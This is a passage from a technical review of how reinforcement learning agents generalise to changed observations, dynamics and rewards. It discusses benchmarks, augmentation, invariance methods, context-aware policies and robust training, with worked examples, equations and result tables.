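They recommend generating some features at random and leaving others under the researcher's control. In Obstacle Tower, a 3D game, the layouts are random but a researcher can set the visual style. MiniHack, a set of grid-based dungeon tasks, lets a researcher specify parts of a level in detail and have the generator fill in the rest. Its simple graphics also save computation when the research question doesn't involve vision. In 2021 only CausalWorld, a simulated robot-manipulation environment, made it easy to test all four kinds of change.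 A newer library, *stable-worldmodel-v1* (2026), has separate controls for visual features such as colour and lighting, geometric ones such as size and position, and physical ones such as friction, mass and gravity.

### The same problems under other names

Part of the apparent neglect arises because Kirk and colleagues excluded theoretical work, multi-agent problems and any method that trains on data from the test environment. The last exclusion removes much of the work on transfer learning and on meta-learning, in which an agent practises on many tasks so that it can learn a new one quickly. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) makes the same distinction between zero-shot generalisation and those two fields.

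Researchers in the excluded fields have worked on non-visual change for years. *Building2Building* (Taboga, Veilleux and colleagues, 2026) begins its overview of generalisation research with meta-learning, including a 2017 method that adapts a policy with a few training updates and a 2016 method that stores what it learns in a recurrent network's memory. Anyone who moves a robot from a simulator to the real world has to deal with changed dynamics, because no simulator gets friction exactly right. Work on goal-conditioned agents, which receive a description of the goal as input, deals with changed rewards.

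Robust reinforcement learning also studies changed dynamics, but it usually aims for the best worst-case return rather than the best average, so a success in one field may look like a failure by the other's measure. Suppose a cautious delivery policy gets a return of 6 on both dry and wet floors, while a fast one gets 10 on dry floors and 4 on wet ones. If the floors are equally common, the fast policy has the higher average, 7 against 6. A robust method would choose the cautious policy, because its worst return is 6 rather than 4.

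Researchers in robust reinforcement learning also lacked a common benchmark. Gu, Shi and colleagues (2025) complain in *Robust Gymnasium* that these researchers often evaluated their methods in one-off environments, some of them overfitted to the proposed algorithm. So "less studied" is too strong for dynamics. It is more defensible to say that separate communities studied dynamics and that their results are hard to compare. The claim holds up better for rewards, since even the work on goals concentrated on simple target states.

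### Benchmarks since 2025

Gu and colleagues built Robust Gymnasium to provide a common test, which the field lacked. It has more than sixty tasks, mainly in robotics and control, and can interfere with what the agent observes, the action it takes, or the environment itself. The interference can be random noise, a deliberate attack or a lasting change, such as lengthening a robot's torso from 0.3 to 0.5. It can occur at every step or only between episodes. Both standard and robust algorithms had serious weaknesses, often when only one part of the process was disturbed. The benchmark is less useful for studying changed goals, because one of its main reward disturbances corrupts the reward signal the agent receives but leaves the goal the same.

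Salaorni, Bonetti and colleagues (2025), in *Gym4ReaL*, found that benchmarks still often left out partial observability and non-stationarity (here, environments that change over time), and built a suite of realistic tasks that includes both. ExORL, the standard benchmark for agents that learn from recorded data and then receive an unfamiliar task, did not cover changed dynamics, so *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Under Partial Observability* (2025) had to modify it to test them.

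Building2Building separates the changes more clearly. Taboga and colleagues generated 6,000 simulated buildings, 1,000 of each of six types, in which an agent controls heating, ventilation and air conditioning. One set of tests changes the reward within the same building, and another changes the building's size, insulation or climate while keeping the reward the same. The remaining tests change the equipment the agent controls or the type of building.

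The reward at each step is

$$r_t = -\frac{1}{Z\tau_T}\sum_{z=1}^{Z}\big(T_z(t)-T_z^{\text{target}}(t)\big)^2 - \frac{w_E}{\tau_E}E(t)$$

where $Z$ is the number of zones, $T_z$ the temperature in zone $z$, and $E$ the energy used per square metre. The constants $\tau_T$ and $\tau_E$ put the two penalties on a similar scale. Taboga and colleagues set the energy weight $w_E$ to 0 or 0.5 and combine each value with three kinds of temperature target: constant, dependent on whether anyone is in the room, or random. The result is six goals for the same building.

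The agent observes the target temperature when it varies, but Taboga and colleagues do not list the energy weight among its observations. A policy that has to work with both weights would need to get the current weight from another source or infer it from the rewards.

One experiment tested changed dynamics on 100 single-zone houses, with a constant target temperature and no energy penalty. A separate agent trained in each test house to show what was achievable. A general agent trained in a different house each episode, and a second general agent did the same but also received building details such as floor area and year of construction. The agents trained in the test houses did best by a wide margin, and the general agent with building details beat the one without them. Both general agents held the temperature near the target in most houses but failed in a few. All the houses were in the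 same climate zone, so the experiment didn't test a move from a mild winter to a severe one.

In their other generalisation experiment, they trained one policy on four building types and tested it on 20 new buildings. It beat a conventional controller in some of them. They did not train an agent on some goals and test it on others in either experiment, although the benchmark includes tasks for this.

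The shortage of environments with changed dynamics has therefore eased. Chapman, Karhadkar and Montúfar (2025), in *Zero-Shot Context Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Few Training Contexts*, study contexts that change both transitions and rewards. New visual tests also continue to appear, such as Cherepanov and colleagues' KAGE-Bench. Taboga and colleagues criticise existing benchmarks for making changes that are too narrow, often just to friction or the position of a target. This evidence suggests that changes in rewards are still studied less than changes in dynamics, but these papers do not repeat the 2021 count, so they don't show how much the imbalance has shrunk.

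### Randomised dynamics can leave little to infer

Adding environments with changed dynamics would help less if agents could do well in them without working out what had changed. Smirnov, Ennadir and colleagues (2026) examined this possibility in *When Does Dynamics Randomization Test Context Inference?* for world models, which learn to predict the next state. Researchers often randomise a hidden setting, such as a mass or a force, and compare a world model that estimates the setting (context inference) with one that does not. If the two perform equally well, the reason may be that context inference is useless, or that there was no room for improvement.

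Smirnov and colleagues measure what is left with a quantity they call predictive headroom. It compares two ideal predictors of the next state $s'$. The first knows the current state $s$ and action $a$, and averages over the contexts that are still plausible given them. The second also knows the context $c$. Headroom is the average improvement from knowing the context:

$$\mathcal{I} = \mathbb{E}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(T_c(\cdot \mid s,a)\,\big\|\,\bar{T}(\cdot \mid s,a)\big)\Big]$$

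Here $T_c$ is the true distribution of next states in context $c$, and $\bar{T}$ is the first predictor's average. The divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how much worse the first predictor does, in nats, the unit of information based on natural logarithms.

Suppose a hidden wind blows east or west with equal probability and pushes an agent one cell per step, while the agent itself moves only north and south. On the first step, knowing the wind determines which of two equally likely columns the agent will land in, so it provides $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ nats of information. After that, the agent's column reveals the wind, so being told the wind direction adds no information. The headroom therefore averages 0.07 nats over ten steps, even though the wind strongly affects the agent on every step.

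Smirnov and colleagues studied three environments. In Wind, a hidden drift pushes an agent around an empty room on a grid. In Resistance, which uses the same room, each action fails with a hidden probability of up to 0.9. In Attractor, a hidden force pulls a moving point towards one of four corners. They recorded 5,000 episodes of random actions in each setting and calculated three quantities:

| Environment | Fixed reference states, state gives no clue to context | Visited states, state gives no clue to context | Visited states, with the clues they contain (headroom) |
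|---|---|---|---|
| Wind | 0.871 | 0.620 | 0.077 |
| Resistance | 0.062 | 0.059 | 0.055 |
| Attractor | 1.006 | 1.006 | 0.109 |

The first column compares the contexts across a fixed set of states and actions, and the second across those the agent encountered. In Wind, this lowers the figure by 29% because the agent spends time against walls, where strong and weak winds blowing into the wall have the same effect. The third column also accounts for what can be inferred about the context from the current state. For example, an agent in the far corner has probably been blown there. This lowers the figure by another 88%.

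Attractor's first two figures are identical because the choice of corner shifts the next state by the same amount everywhere away from the boundaries. Its headroom is about 11% of that figure, since a steady pull shows up in the point's position and velocity.

Resistance also has little headroom, but here the reason is that the context has little effect on a single step. Four of the seven actions do nothing in an empty room, so the agent stays put whether they succeed or fail. Even for an action that has an effect, such as turning, knowing the failure rate provides only about 0.15 nats of information, because a single success or failure could happen under almost any rate.

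Smirnov and colleagues checked that the state was accumulating evidence by periodically resetting it without changing the context. In Wind, moving the agent to a random position and direction every ten steps raised headroom from 0.078 to 0.411, and every two steps raised it to 0.723. In Attractor, resetting position and velocity every ten steps raised headroom from 0.112 to 0.473. Resetting position alone, which left evidence of the force in the velocity, raised it only to 0.143. The resets also changed which states the agent visited, so they do not isolate the effect of the lost evidence.

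Reversed controls would leave the agent much more to infer. If an agent moves left and right at random, its position has the same distribution whether or not its controls are reversed, so it can't tell from its position which is the case. Widening the range of a hidden setting does not remove the need to check whether the agent's position reveals that setting. In Wind, headroom stayed low even as the wind grew stronger.

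The measure is a limited guide to whether an agent should infer its context. It concerns one-step prediction under random actions, and Smirnov and colleagues did not train policies or compare returns. A trained policy would visit different states, so its headroom would differ. Small differences in prediction can also matter over a whole journey. For example, a failure rate that barely affects the next-step forecast could determine whether the delivery robot has time for the longer route. A component that estimates the context may also make a world model easier to train, even when the state already contains the evidence.

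Smirnov and colleagues suggest that researchers report headroom alongside the settings they randomise. They name RWRL and CARL (a collection of environments with adjustable contexts) as examples of suites with hidden physical settings. They did not measure headroom in either, so it is unknown how many earlier comparisons had too little headroom to show a benefit.

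## Which computer-vision methods carry over, and where do they fail?

Most methods that reinforcement learning borrowed from computer vision aim to keep the agent's output the same when the image changes in irrelevant ways. This suits a delivery robot when the lighting changes, but not when the floor is wet and it should brake earlier. How well a borrowed method carries over depends on who decides what the agent should ignore, and on whether that decision still holds once the dynamics, states or reward have changed.

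### Augmenting images

Kirk and colleagues say that data augmentation can be understood either as adding randomly altered images to the training data or as penalising the network whenever it gives different outputs for two versions of one image. In both cases the engineer assumes that the alteration leaves the right action unchanged. This is true of recolouring a corridor, but not of mirroring the image, unless the engineer also mirrors the steering command.

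An early example is UCB-DrAC, which Raileanu and colleagues published in 2021. It penalises differences that augmentation causes in the policy's output and the network's estimate of future return, and it automatically picks the most useful augmentation during training. The choice matters because an augmentation that helps in one game can ruin performance in another, as random cropping did in Cherepanov and colleagues' platform game. UCB-DrAC raised training and test scores on generated game levels. Kirk and colleagues' table lists data augmentation only under changed observations and changed states, and the entries under states come from games whose seeds change backgrounds along with layouts.

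Unlike an image classifier, a reinforcement learning agent collects its own data, so if it learns badly from heavily augmented images, it goes on to collect worse data. One solution that Kirk and colleagues describe is to train an expert policy with mild augmentation, then train a second policy to copy it under strong augmentation.

*VIGOR* (Park, Myung and colleagues, 2026) addresses a related problem in agents that plan with a world model. These agents encode the camera image as a list of numbers, then predict how those numbers will change over several steps. If an unfamiliar background distorts the first encoding, the error carries over into every later prediction.

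VIGOR gives half of each training batch a small random shift, and the other half the same kind of shift followed by a strong disturbance. The world model has to predict the same future from both. At each step the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \big\|\, d_\theta(\hat z_t, a_t) - z_{t+1} \,\big\|^2$$

where $\hat z_t$ is the current encoding, which may start from a disturbed image, $d_\theta$ is the learned dynamics model, and $z_{t+1}$ is the encoding of the next image with only a small shift. A second loss pulls together the encodings of mildly and strongly altered versions of the same image.

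Park and colleagues trained agents on clean images and tested them under seven kinds of visual distraction, on six simulated movement tasks (DeepMind Control) and four robot manipulation tasks (Robosuite).

| Method | Mean return, DeepMind Control | Mean return, Robosuite |
|---|---|---|
| TD-MPC2 (the agent VIGOR builds on) | 599.1 | 40.2 |
| SRM (best of the other methods) | 752.0 | 91.8 |
| VIGOR | 777.6 | 131.8 |

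VIGOR's lead over SRM is 3.4% on the first benchmark and 43.6% on the second. Averaging only the middle half of the results shrinks the second lead to 16.2%, so some of it comes from unusually high scores. On a subset of the Robosuite tasks, removing the prediction loss cut the return to 46% of the full method's, while removing the loss on the encodings cut it to 88%. Robustness therefore depended more on consistent predictions than on consistent encodings alone.

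The prediction loss trains the world model to predict the same outcome when the background changes. But the next image always comes from the training environment, so a model trained on dry floors learns to predict dry-floor motion under any lighting. Park and colleagues leave changed dynamics and tasks to future work. Rotated cameras, which change the image's geometry as well as its colours, also remained difficult.

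### When does altered data obey the rules?

An engineer might try to prepare an agent for changed dynamics by altering recorded states instead of images. Suppose an object falls from 100 metres with gravity at 10 metres per second squared and no air resistance. The engineer records its height and velocity every second, then multiplies all these values by 1.2 to get more data.

| Time (s) | Height (m) | Velocity (m/s) | Height × 1.2 | Velocity × 1.2 |
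|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 120 | 0 |
| 1 | 95 | −10 | 114 | −12 |
| 2 | 80 | −20 | 96 | −24 |
| 3 | 55 | −30 | 66 | −36 |

In the altered record the object speeds up by 12 metres per second every second, so the data fit gravity of 12. The equations of motion explain why. Over a time step $\Delta t$, with $h$ for height, $v$ for velocity and $g$ for gravity,

$$v' = v - g\,\Delta t, \qquad h' = h + v\,\Delta t - \tfrac{1}{2} g\,\Delta t^2.$$

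Multiplying both equations by 1.2 gives the same equations with $1.2g$ in place of $g$, whereas brightening a video of the fall would leave $g$ at 10.

The altered record is useful if the agent will act where gravity is 12, but wrong if gravity is still 10. Mixing the two records without labels creates a conflict. An object falling at 12 metres per second will be falling at 22 a second later under the original gravity, but at 24 according to the altered data. A model trained on both cases equally often, without gravity as an input, will predict about 23, which is wrong in both. Labelling each record with its gravity removes the conflict.

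An augmentation is valid if the altered state, action, reward and next state together obey the rules of the target environment. With tildes for altered quantities, this means

$$\tilde s' \sim T_{\text{target}}(\cdot \mid \tilde s, \tilde a), \qquad \tilde r = R_{\text{target}}(\tilde s, \tilde a).$$

All four parts of the record matter. Suppose gravity speeds up a landing craft's fall by 10 metres per second every second, and its engine slows the fall by 5, so its downward speed grows by 5. Scaling the record by 1.2 raises gravity to 12 and the growth in speed to 6. If the engine still supplied 5, the speed would actually grow by 7, so the engineer has to scale the action to 6 as well. If the engine can't supply 6, the altered record describes something the craft can't do. The engineer also has to check the reward. If landing at up to 2 metres per second earns a point, a craft that touched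 down at 1.8 earned it, but the scaled craft touches down at 2.16 and shouldn't. Copying the old reward would teach the agent that landing too fast is safe.

Corrado and Hanna (2023), in *Understanding when Dynamics-Invariant Data Augmentations Benefit Model-Free Reinforcement Learning Updates*, study augmentations that turn every valid transition into another valid one, which they call dynamics-invariant. A transition is valid if the environment could produce it and the reward is correct. Adding 50 metres to every height would have been valid under the original gravity, at least while the object is in the air, because the object still speeds up by 10 metres per second every second.

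The definition excludes most image augmentation, since a simulator never produces an image of a robot blended with an unrelated photograph. Image augmentation can still work because the underlying state follows the environment's dynamics. The definition also requires only that each record be possible, regardless of how likely it is. If a floor makes a robot skid once in a hundred steps, an augmentation that produces a skid in half its records still meets the definition.

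In one of Corrado and Hanna's tests, an agent had to reach a random goal on a flat surface. They made one altered copy of each transition, either by moving the agent to another position or by rotating the agent and goal together. Agents that learned from these copies improved faster than agents that collected twice as much real data. Moving the agent worked nearly as well as collecting eight times as much real data. In experiments with a simulated robot arm, covering more states and actions often helped much more than adding examples of success.

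Such data could help an agent that later enters an unfamiliar part of the room, although Corrado and Hanna measured how quickly agents learned, not how well they performed in new contexts. It does not prepare the agent for a slippery floor, because every altered transition follows the training environment's dynamics by design.

Counterfactual augmentation, which Pitis and colleagues introduced in 2020, combines parts of different records. If a robot arm pushes a block in one record while a ball lies still in a far corner, and the ball rolls in another, joining the arm and block from the first to the rolling ball from the second gives a new transition that obeys the same physics. This works only while the parts don't affect each other. If the ball rolls into the arm's path, the combined record will show the two passing through each other. The method therefore includes a way to detect which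 parts are independent at a given moment. It can supply new combinations of states, but they all follow the original dynamics.

The same reasoning applies to goals. As long as the goal doesn't affect the dynamics, an engineer can replace the goal in a recorded transition and recompute the reward to get a valid transition for the new goal.

### Calculating data for a nearby context

Chapman and colleagues do what the scaled record did by accident, and generate data for contexts in which the agent has never acted. They start from the Bellman equation, which defines the value $Q$ of an action as the immediate reward plus the discounted value of what follows:

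$$Q(s,a,c) = \mathbb{E}\big[R_c + \gamma\, Q(s',a',c)\big]$$

Learning $Q$ for a new context $c$ normally requires transitions from that context. Their context-enhanced Bellman equation replaces the unknown dynamics and rewards with straight-line approximations around the training context $c_0$. For deterministic dynamics, let $f_c(s,a)$ be the next state. A recorded next state $s'$ and reward $r$ then become

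$$\tilde s' = s' + \frac{\partial f_c}{\partial c}\,\Delta c, \qquad \tilde r = r + \frac{\partial R_c}{\partial c}\,\Delta c + \frac{\partial R_c}{\partial s'}\frac{\partial f_c}{\partial c}\,\Delta c$$

where $\Delta c = c - c_0$ and the derivatives are those at $c_0$. The reward has two corrections because the context can change it directly, as when the goal moves, or indirectly through the next state.

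For the falling object, raising gravity by 1 metre per second squared lowers the velocity after one second by 1 metre per second and the height by half a metre. In the original record, the object was at 95 metres after one second, with a velocity of −10 metres per second. Raising gravity by 2 changes these to 94 metres and −12 metres per second, the exact values for an object dropped from 100 metres under gravity of 12. Unlike scaling, the correction does not change the starting height or the action.

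The correction is exact here because gravity enters the equations of motion linearly. An error arises in one of Chapman and colleagues' own tasks, where the next state is $s + a + c$ and the reward is the next state times the context $c$. In a one-dimensional version, suppose $c_0 = 0.5$ and the recorded next state is 1, so the reward is 0.5. At $c = 0.7$ the next state would be 1.2 and the reward 0.84. The approximation gets the state right but gives a reward of $0.5 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.80$, which is too low by $(\Delta c)^2 = 0.04$.

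Chapman and colleagues prove that the error in $Q$ generally grows with the square of the distance from the training context, so doubling the distance roughly quadruples the worst error. The proof requires smooth dynamics, rewards and policies. It also requires a lower discount factor when small differences in state can grow more from one step to the next. If differences can double at each step, the discount factor has to be below 0.5. At the usual 0.99, the proof covers only systems in which differences hardly grow.

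The algorithm collects transitions in the training context, makes a small random change to the context of each one, computes the corrected reward and next state, and trains on the result. The policy receives the altered context as an input, so it can learn to act differently under different gravities. Chapman and colleagues compared this method with training on the original data alone and with a small-scale version of domain randomisation, which collects real data from the nearby contexts.

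On a pendulum with variable gravity and a variable goal, training with either the calculated data or the real data gave consistently better results than training on the original data alone. For some goals, the calculated data did much better than the real data. With a simulated cheetah that had to run at a requested speed, the two did about equally well and beat the original data at most speeds, but above 2.6 the agent trained only on the original data did best. With a four-legged robot that had to walk in a requested direction, the calculated data matched the real data for most directions but did worse over one range of them. The method therefore works for some changed rewards as well as for changed dynamics, within a limited distance of the training conditions.

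The method also requires that the agent be told the context at test time and that the engineer have the derivatives. Someone who has the equations could often simulate the new context instead, so the method should be most useful when the data come from a physical machine and new contexts are expensive to build.

The smoothness requirement is also restrictive. A box resting on a slope stays still until friction falls below some threshold, then slides. While the box is at rest, a slight change in friction doesn't move it, so the derivative is zero. The calculated data will therefore show the box staying still however much the engineer changes the friction.

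### Regularisation

Regularisation makes it harder for a network to fit its training data in elaborate ways. Dropout randomly switches off parts of the network during training, so that it can't rely on one combination of features. Weight decay pulls weights towards zero. Batch normalisation rescales the signals inside the network using the average and spread of each training batch. The engineer doesn't need to know what will change at test time, but has to assume that a simpler policy that does well in training will also do well elsewhere.

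Cobbe and colleagues tested these techniques in 2019 on CoinRun, a platform game with generated levels. According to Kirk and colleagues, dropout, batch normalisation, weight decay, image augmentation and a bonus for varied actions each improved generalisation. Combining them all added only a little, which suggests that they were largely correcting the same fault. That fault may well be memorising the training levels, since each technique makes that harder.

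Kirk and colleagues' table lists the techniques under all kinds of change, but the CoinRun result provides little evidence about changed physics or goals. Regularisation can stop an agent from using the wrong information, but it can't supply information the agent lacks. In the ten-step game with a hidden context, every state-only policy averages 5 points, so weight decay can't help. If the agent observes the friction, regularisation might help it behave sensibly at friction values between those it trained on, because a simpler function is less likely to change sharply between them.

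A more specialised form of regularisation, which penalises the policy for the information it takes from its observations, provides some evidence on changed dynamics. Eysenbach and colleagues (2021) trained a policy this way together with a model that predicts future states from earlier ones. The agent depended less on each new observation, which made it more robust. They didn't compare the method with others on the standard generalisation benchmarks. The approach could also backfire, because a robot that relies more on predictions learned on dry floors, and less on its sensors, may be slow to detect that it is skidding.

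### Learning what to ignore

Augmentation requires an engineer to know which features are irrelevant, while methods that learn invariance try to discover them by comparing several training contexts. Zhang, Lyle and colleagues (2020), in *Invariant Causal Prediction for Block MDPs*, apply this idea to environments that differ only in their observations and share the same underlying states, dynamics and reward. They also assume that each observation is enough to identify the underlying state.

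The method uses the fact that a cause predicts its effect in the same way in every environment, whereas a coincidence may hold in one and fail in another. It starts with the reward and looks for variables that predict it equally well in all the training environments. It then looks for the causes of those variables, and repeats the search until it finds no new variables.

The repetition matters in CartPole, a standard task in which a moving cart balances a pole. The cart's position and the pole's angle are enough to predict the current reward, but future rewards also depend on how fast the cart and pole are moving. A method that kept only the causes of the current reward would discard both velocities, and an agent that can't tell whether the pole is falling or rising will struggle to balance it.

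Zhang and colleagues ran a small test with three variables, one of which had no influence on the other two. After training in three environments, the method dropped that variable, and its predictions stayed accurate when new environments gave the variable unusual values. An ordinary linear predictor kept the variable, and its error grew without limit.

The number of possible sets of variables grows exponentially with the number of variables, so this search is impractical for images. Zhang and colleagues instead train a neural network to encode each image, and a classifier to predict from the encoding which environment the image came from. They adjust the encoder until the classifier can do little better than chance. On a simulated cheetah, training with two background colours gave better predictions on new colours than training with one. Another invariance method did better on new camera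 angles, but only after heavy tuning.

They also tested a full reinforcement learning agent on a version of CartPole with a misleading shortcut. The agent received a slightly noisy version of the true state and a clean copy multiplied by 1 or 2 in training and by 3 at test. An agent trained on the pooled data could do well in training by using the clean copy, but this failed when the multiplier changed. The invariant agent had a much smaller generalisation gap.

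The assumption behind this method fails if gravity differs between the training environments, because no set of positions and velocities predicts the next velocity in the same way at both gravities. If the agent observes gravity, the search can keep it as one of the causes. In the image version, however, training pushes the encoder to remove the evidence of gravity, because differences in how fast objects fall help the classifier guess the environment. This discards information that a context-aware policy needs, whereas removing the differences between environments would be harmless if they differed only in colour.

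Sonar, Pacelli and Majumdar (2020), in *Invariant Policy Optimization*, look for invariance in the choice of action instead. They want an encoding $\Phi$ of the observations and a single rule $\pi$ for acting on it, such that the rule is optimal in every training environment $d$:

$$\max_{\Phi,\,\pi} \sum_d R^d(\pi \circ \Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \pi \in \arg\max_{\bar\pi} R^d(\bar\pi \circ \Phi) \ \text{ for every } d$$

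Here $R^d$ is the return in environment $d$. The algorithm gives each environment its own policy and chooses actions using the average of these policies. It improves them in turn until no policy can be changed to raise the return in its own environment. The constraint amounts to requiring that the best actions be the same across the training environments, as Sonar and colleagues state. If some environments reversed the controls and the agent could not detect the reversal, no policy would satisfy this constraint.

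Sonar and colleagues report that the invariant method did significantly better than PPO on unseen environments in two tests. In the first, a robot had to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. It trained with red and green keys and was tested with other colours. The second test changed the dynamics: a simulated robot had to open doors whose physical properties varied. After training on doors with little hinge friction, PPO agents tended to open them with the outside of the robot's hook, while agents trained with the invariant method tended to find a secure hooking grip.

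Invariance can help with the doors because a secure grip opens both loose and stiff ones. Benad and colleagues' overlapping tasks also have one way of acting that works throughout the range. A robot that has to brake before a wall may have no equally good compromise, because the braking distance that suits a dry floor is too short on a wet one.

The same feature can be irrelevant in one task and essential in another. One method in Kirk and colleagues' survey trains the encoder so that its output doesn't reveal how much of the episode has passed. This helps in Procgen, where elapsed time doesn't affect the best action but an agent can use it to memorise levels. But a delivery robot with a deadline needs to know the time, because it may have to take a riskier short cut near the end. Similarly, training the robot to ignore reflections will make it more reliable under new lamps, but may also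 teach it to ignore the shine that shows a floor is wet.

Lyu, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding What Affects the Generalization Gap in Visual Reinforcement Learning*, put a mathematical limit on how much a change can cost a fixed policy over steps 0 to $T$:

$$|J_{\text{test}} - J_{\text{train}}| \le \lambda\zeta\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^t\,\frac{\nu^t-1}{\nu-1} + \lambda\epsilon\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^t\nu^t + L\varrho\,\frac{1-\gamma^{T+1}}{1-\gamma}$$

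The three terms come from the difference in dynamics $\zeta$, the difference in starting states $\epsilon$, and the distance $\varrho$ between the encodings of a clean image and a distorted one. $\nu$ limits how much a small difference in state can grow per step, while $\lambda$ and $L$ reflect how sensitive the rewards and the policy are. A perfectly invariant encoder makes $\varrho$ zero and removes the third term, but the first two remain and can be large. For example, if the dynamics shift the state by 0.01 per step and differences grow by 10% per step, the two trajectories may be 11.6 units apart after 50 steps, compared with at most 0.5 without that growth.

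Lyu and colleagues call the first two terms uncontrollable and conclude that reducing the third is the most important way to shrink the gap. This is sensible when the change is mostly visual, but the bound understates the third term. The proof compares rewards along the same sequence of states, with and without the distortion, so it leaves out how errors from misread images compound. Allowing for this would make the third term grow with $\nu^t$ too. The first two terms are also uncontrollable only for a fixed policy of the kind the theorem covers, since a policy that detects the wet floor can change how it drives.

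### Pre-trained encoders

An engineer can also take an encoder already trained on a large collection of images and train only the policy on top of it. If those images include many kinds of lighting and background, the encoder will ideally represent a doorway in much the same way under any lamp. This approach assumes that the features useful for the original images are also the ones the robot needs. Yuan and colleagues (2022) used a pre-trained image encoder this way to get representations that carry over from training to test environments, and Lyu and colleagues count their method among those that do well under visual distraction.

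Some methods get a similar separation without a large outside dataset. Kirk and colleagues describe one that trains only the encoder on altered images and trains the policy on the originals, which avoids the instability that strong alterations cause. Another, by James and colleagues (2019), learns to translate any image of a scene into one standard version, and the policy receives only that version. This method improved the transfer of a grasping policy from simulation to a real robot.

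These results concern changes in appearance. An encoder that processes one image at a time may recognise a puddle, but it can't detect that a closed box is heavier than usual or that a motor has weakened. Those changes show up in how the world responds to the robot's actions, which a collection of still photographs doesn't record. Even when the encoder recognises the puddle, the policy still has to learn how puddles affect braking.

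Pre-training helps more when the goal changes, provided the goal is given to the agent in words. Kirk and colleagues describe two methods that use a pre-trained language model to encode instructions, and both did better on instructions the agent had never seen. A language model may already represent "take the parcel to the archive" and "bring the package to the records room" as nearly the same request, so a policy that can follow one has a good chance of following the other. A request to do something the policy has never learned, such as stacking the parcels, is harder, because the policy can't learn how to do it from the meaning of the instruction alone.

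## How can an agent cope with changed dynamics?

A wet floor or a weak motor changes how the delivery robot moves in response to its commands. Engineers can look for one way of driving that works acceptably on every floor they expect. If they can measure the friction, they can instead give the policy the measurement so that it can drive differently on each floor. Otherwise, they can train the robot to estimate what it needs to know from its recent movements.

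### What each strategy maximises

Let $J_c(\pi)$ be the expected return of policy $\pi$ in context $c$, and let $p$ be the distribution from which the engineers draw training contexts. Domain randomisation looks for the state-only policy with the highest average return:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{c\sim p}\big[J_c(\pi)\big]$$

Robust reinforcement learning maximises the return in the worst context of a set $C$ that the engineers choose:

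$$\max_\pi\; \min_{c\in C} J_c(\pi)$$

A context-aware policy also maximises an average, but it can choose a different action in the same state when the context differs:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{c\sim p}\big[J_c\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s,c)\big)\big]$$

If the context is hidden, a second network estimates it from the last few states and actions, and the policy receives this estimate $\hat c_t$ instead.

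In the earlier example of two delivery policies, domain randomisation favours the fast one and robust learning favours the cautious one. A robot that measures friction can drive fast on dry floors, for a return of 10, and cautiously on wet ones, for a return of 6. Its average of 8 beats the fast policy's 7, and its worst return is as good as the cautious policy's. A robot that has to infer the friction will usually do a little worse, because it drives the first few metres without a good estimate.

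Knowing the context cannot lower the best achievable return, because a policy can ignore it. The extra input can still make training harder, as Benad and colleagues found with their walking robot.

### Caution and compromise

Suppose the robot is $x$ metres to the right of a corridor's centre, and a steering command $a$ moves it sideways by $c \cdot a$, where $c$ is the strength of the steering on that floor:

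$$x' = x + c\,a$$

A robot that knows $c$ can return to the centre in one step with the command $a = -x/c$. A state-only policy has to give the same command at a given $x$, whatever the strength. If that command is $a = -kx$, a fraction $1 - kc$ of the error remains after one step.

If the strength is 0.5 or 1.5 with equal probability, the value of $k$ that minimises the average squared error after one step is 0.8. At the average strength of 1, the best value would be 1, so averaging has made the robot steer more gently than it should on an average floor. With weak steering, 60% of the error remains after each step, and with strong steering the robot overshoots by 20%. The error still shrinks at every step in both cases, and at most 8% is left after five steps, so one policy can handle both floors, though neither perfectly.

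Now let the strength be 1 or −1, so that the controls may be reversed. The average squared error is then $(1 + k^2)x^2$, which is lowest at $k = 0$, so the best compromise is not to steer at all. A robot that kept $k = 0.8$ would do well with normal controls, but with reversed ones its error would grow by 80% at every step. This is the kind of conflict behind the actuator-inversion lemma.

Beukman, Jarvis and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamics Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Context-Aware Policies*, prove a related result for an agent that has to reach a location set by a hidden context. If moving towards one location means moving away from another, a state-only policy has to visit the possible locations one after the other, and in some families of tasks it does arbitrarily badly on average. If the target areas share some ground, the agent can go straight there and lose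 little.

With strengths of 0.5 and 1.5, worst-case training instead sets $k$ to 1, which leaves half the error in either case. The robust policy steers harder than the averaging one because the averaging policy's worst outcome here occurs at the weaker strength. If the engineers add a strength of 3 to the set, the best worst-case value of $k$ drops to 0.57. On an ordinary floor with a strength of 1, the robot now leaves 43% of the error after each step, where $k = 1$ would have left none. This happens even if the robot never meets a floor with a strength of 3. Biedenkapp criticises averaging in general for producing policies that are suboptimal in individual environments, and worst-case training for producing highly conservative ones.

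### An early comparison of standard and specialised algorithms

In *Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Packer, Gao and colleagues tested whether methods designed for varied dynamics did better than ordinary algorithms trained on varied environments. Their six tasks were four classic control problems, such as balancing a pole on a cart, and two simulated robots, a one-legged hopper and a two-legged "half-cheetah". In each task they varied two or three physical settings, such as mass, length or friction.

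Every task had three versions. The fixed version used the default settings, the random version drew each setting from a range around its default, and the extreme version drew it from just outside that range. For example, the half-cheetah's friction was 0.8 in the fixed version, 0.5–1.1 in the random one, and either 0.2–0.5 or 1.1–1.4 in the extreme one.

Packer and colleagues combined each of the standard algorithms, PPO and A2C, with two specialised methods, EPOpt and RL². EPOpt is a softened form of worst-case training that maximises the average return over the worst fraction of environments. In their experiments, it used all episodes for the first 100 rounds of training and then only the worst 10 of every 100. RL² gives a recurrent network the recent states, actions and rewards, and keeps the network's memory between episodes in the same environment so that the agent can adapt. Each agent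 trained for 15,000 episodes. The RL² agents played two episodes in each test environment, and only the second counted, so they had more time to adapt than the usual definition of zero-shot generalisation allows.

Packer and colleagues measured how often an agent reached a set goal, such as walking 20 metres. Unlike the return, this measure doesn't change when a heavier robot uses more energy. "Interpolation" below means training and testing on the random version. "Extrapolation" combines three harder shifts between training and testing: fixed to random, fixed to extreme, and random to extreme.

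| Algorithm | Success, fixed version | Interpolation | Extrapolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2C | 78% | 77% | 64% |
| PPO | 78% | 71% | 48% |
| EPOpt with A2C | 2% | 8% | 2% |
| EPOpt with PPO | 85% | 85% | 59% |
| RL² with A2C | 46% | 46% | 34% |
| RL² with PPO | 22% | 30% | 21% |

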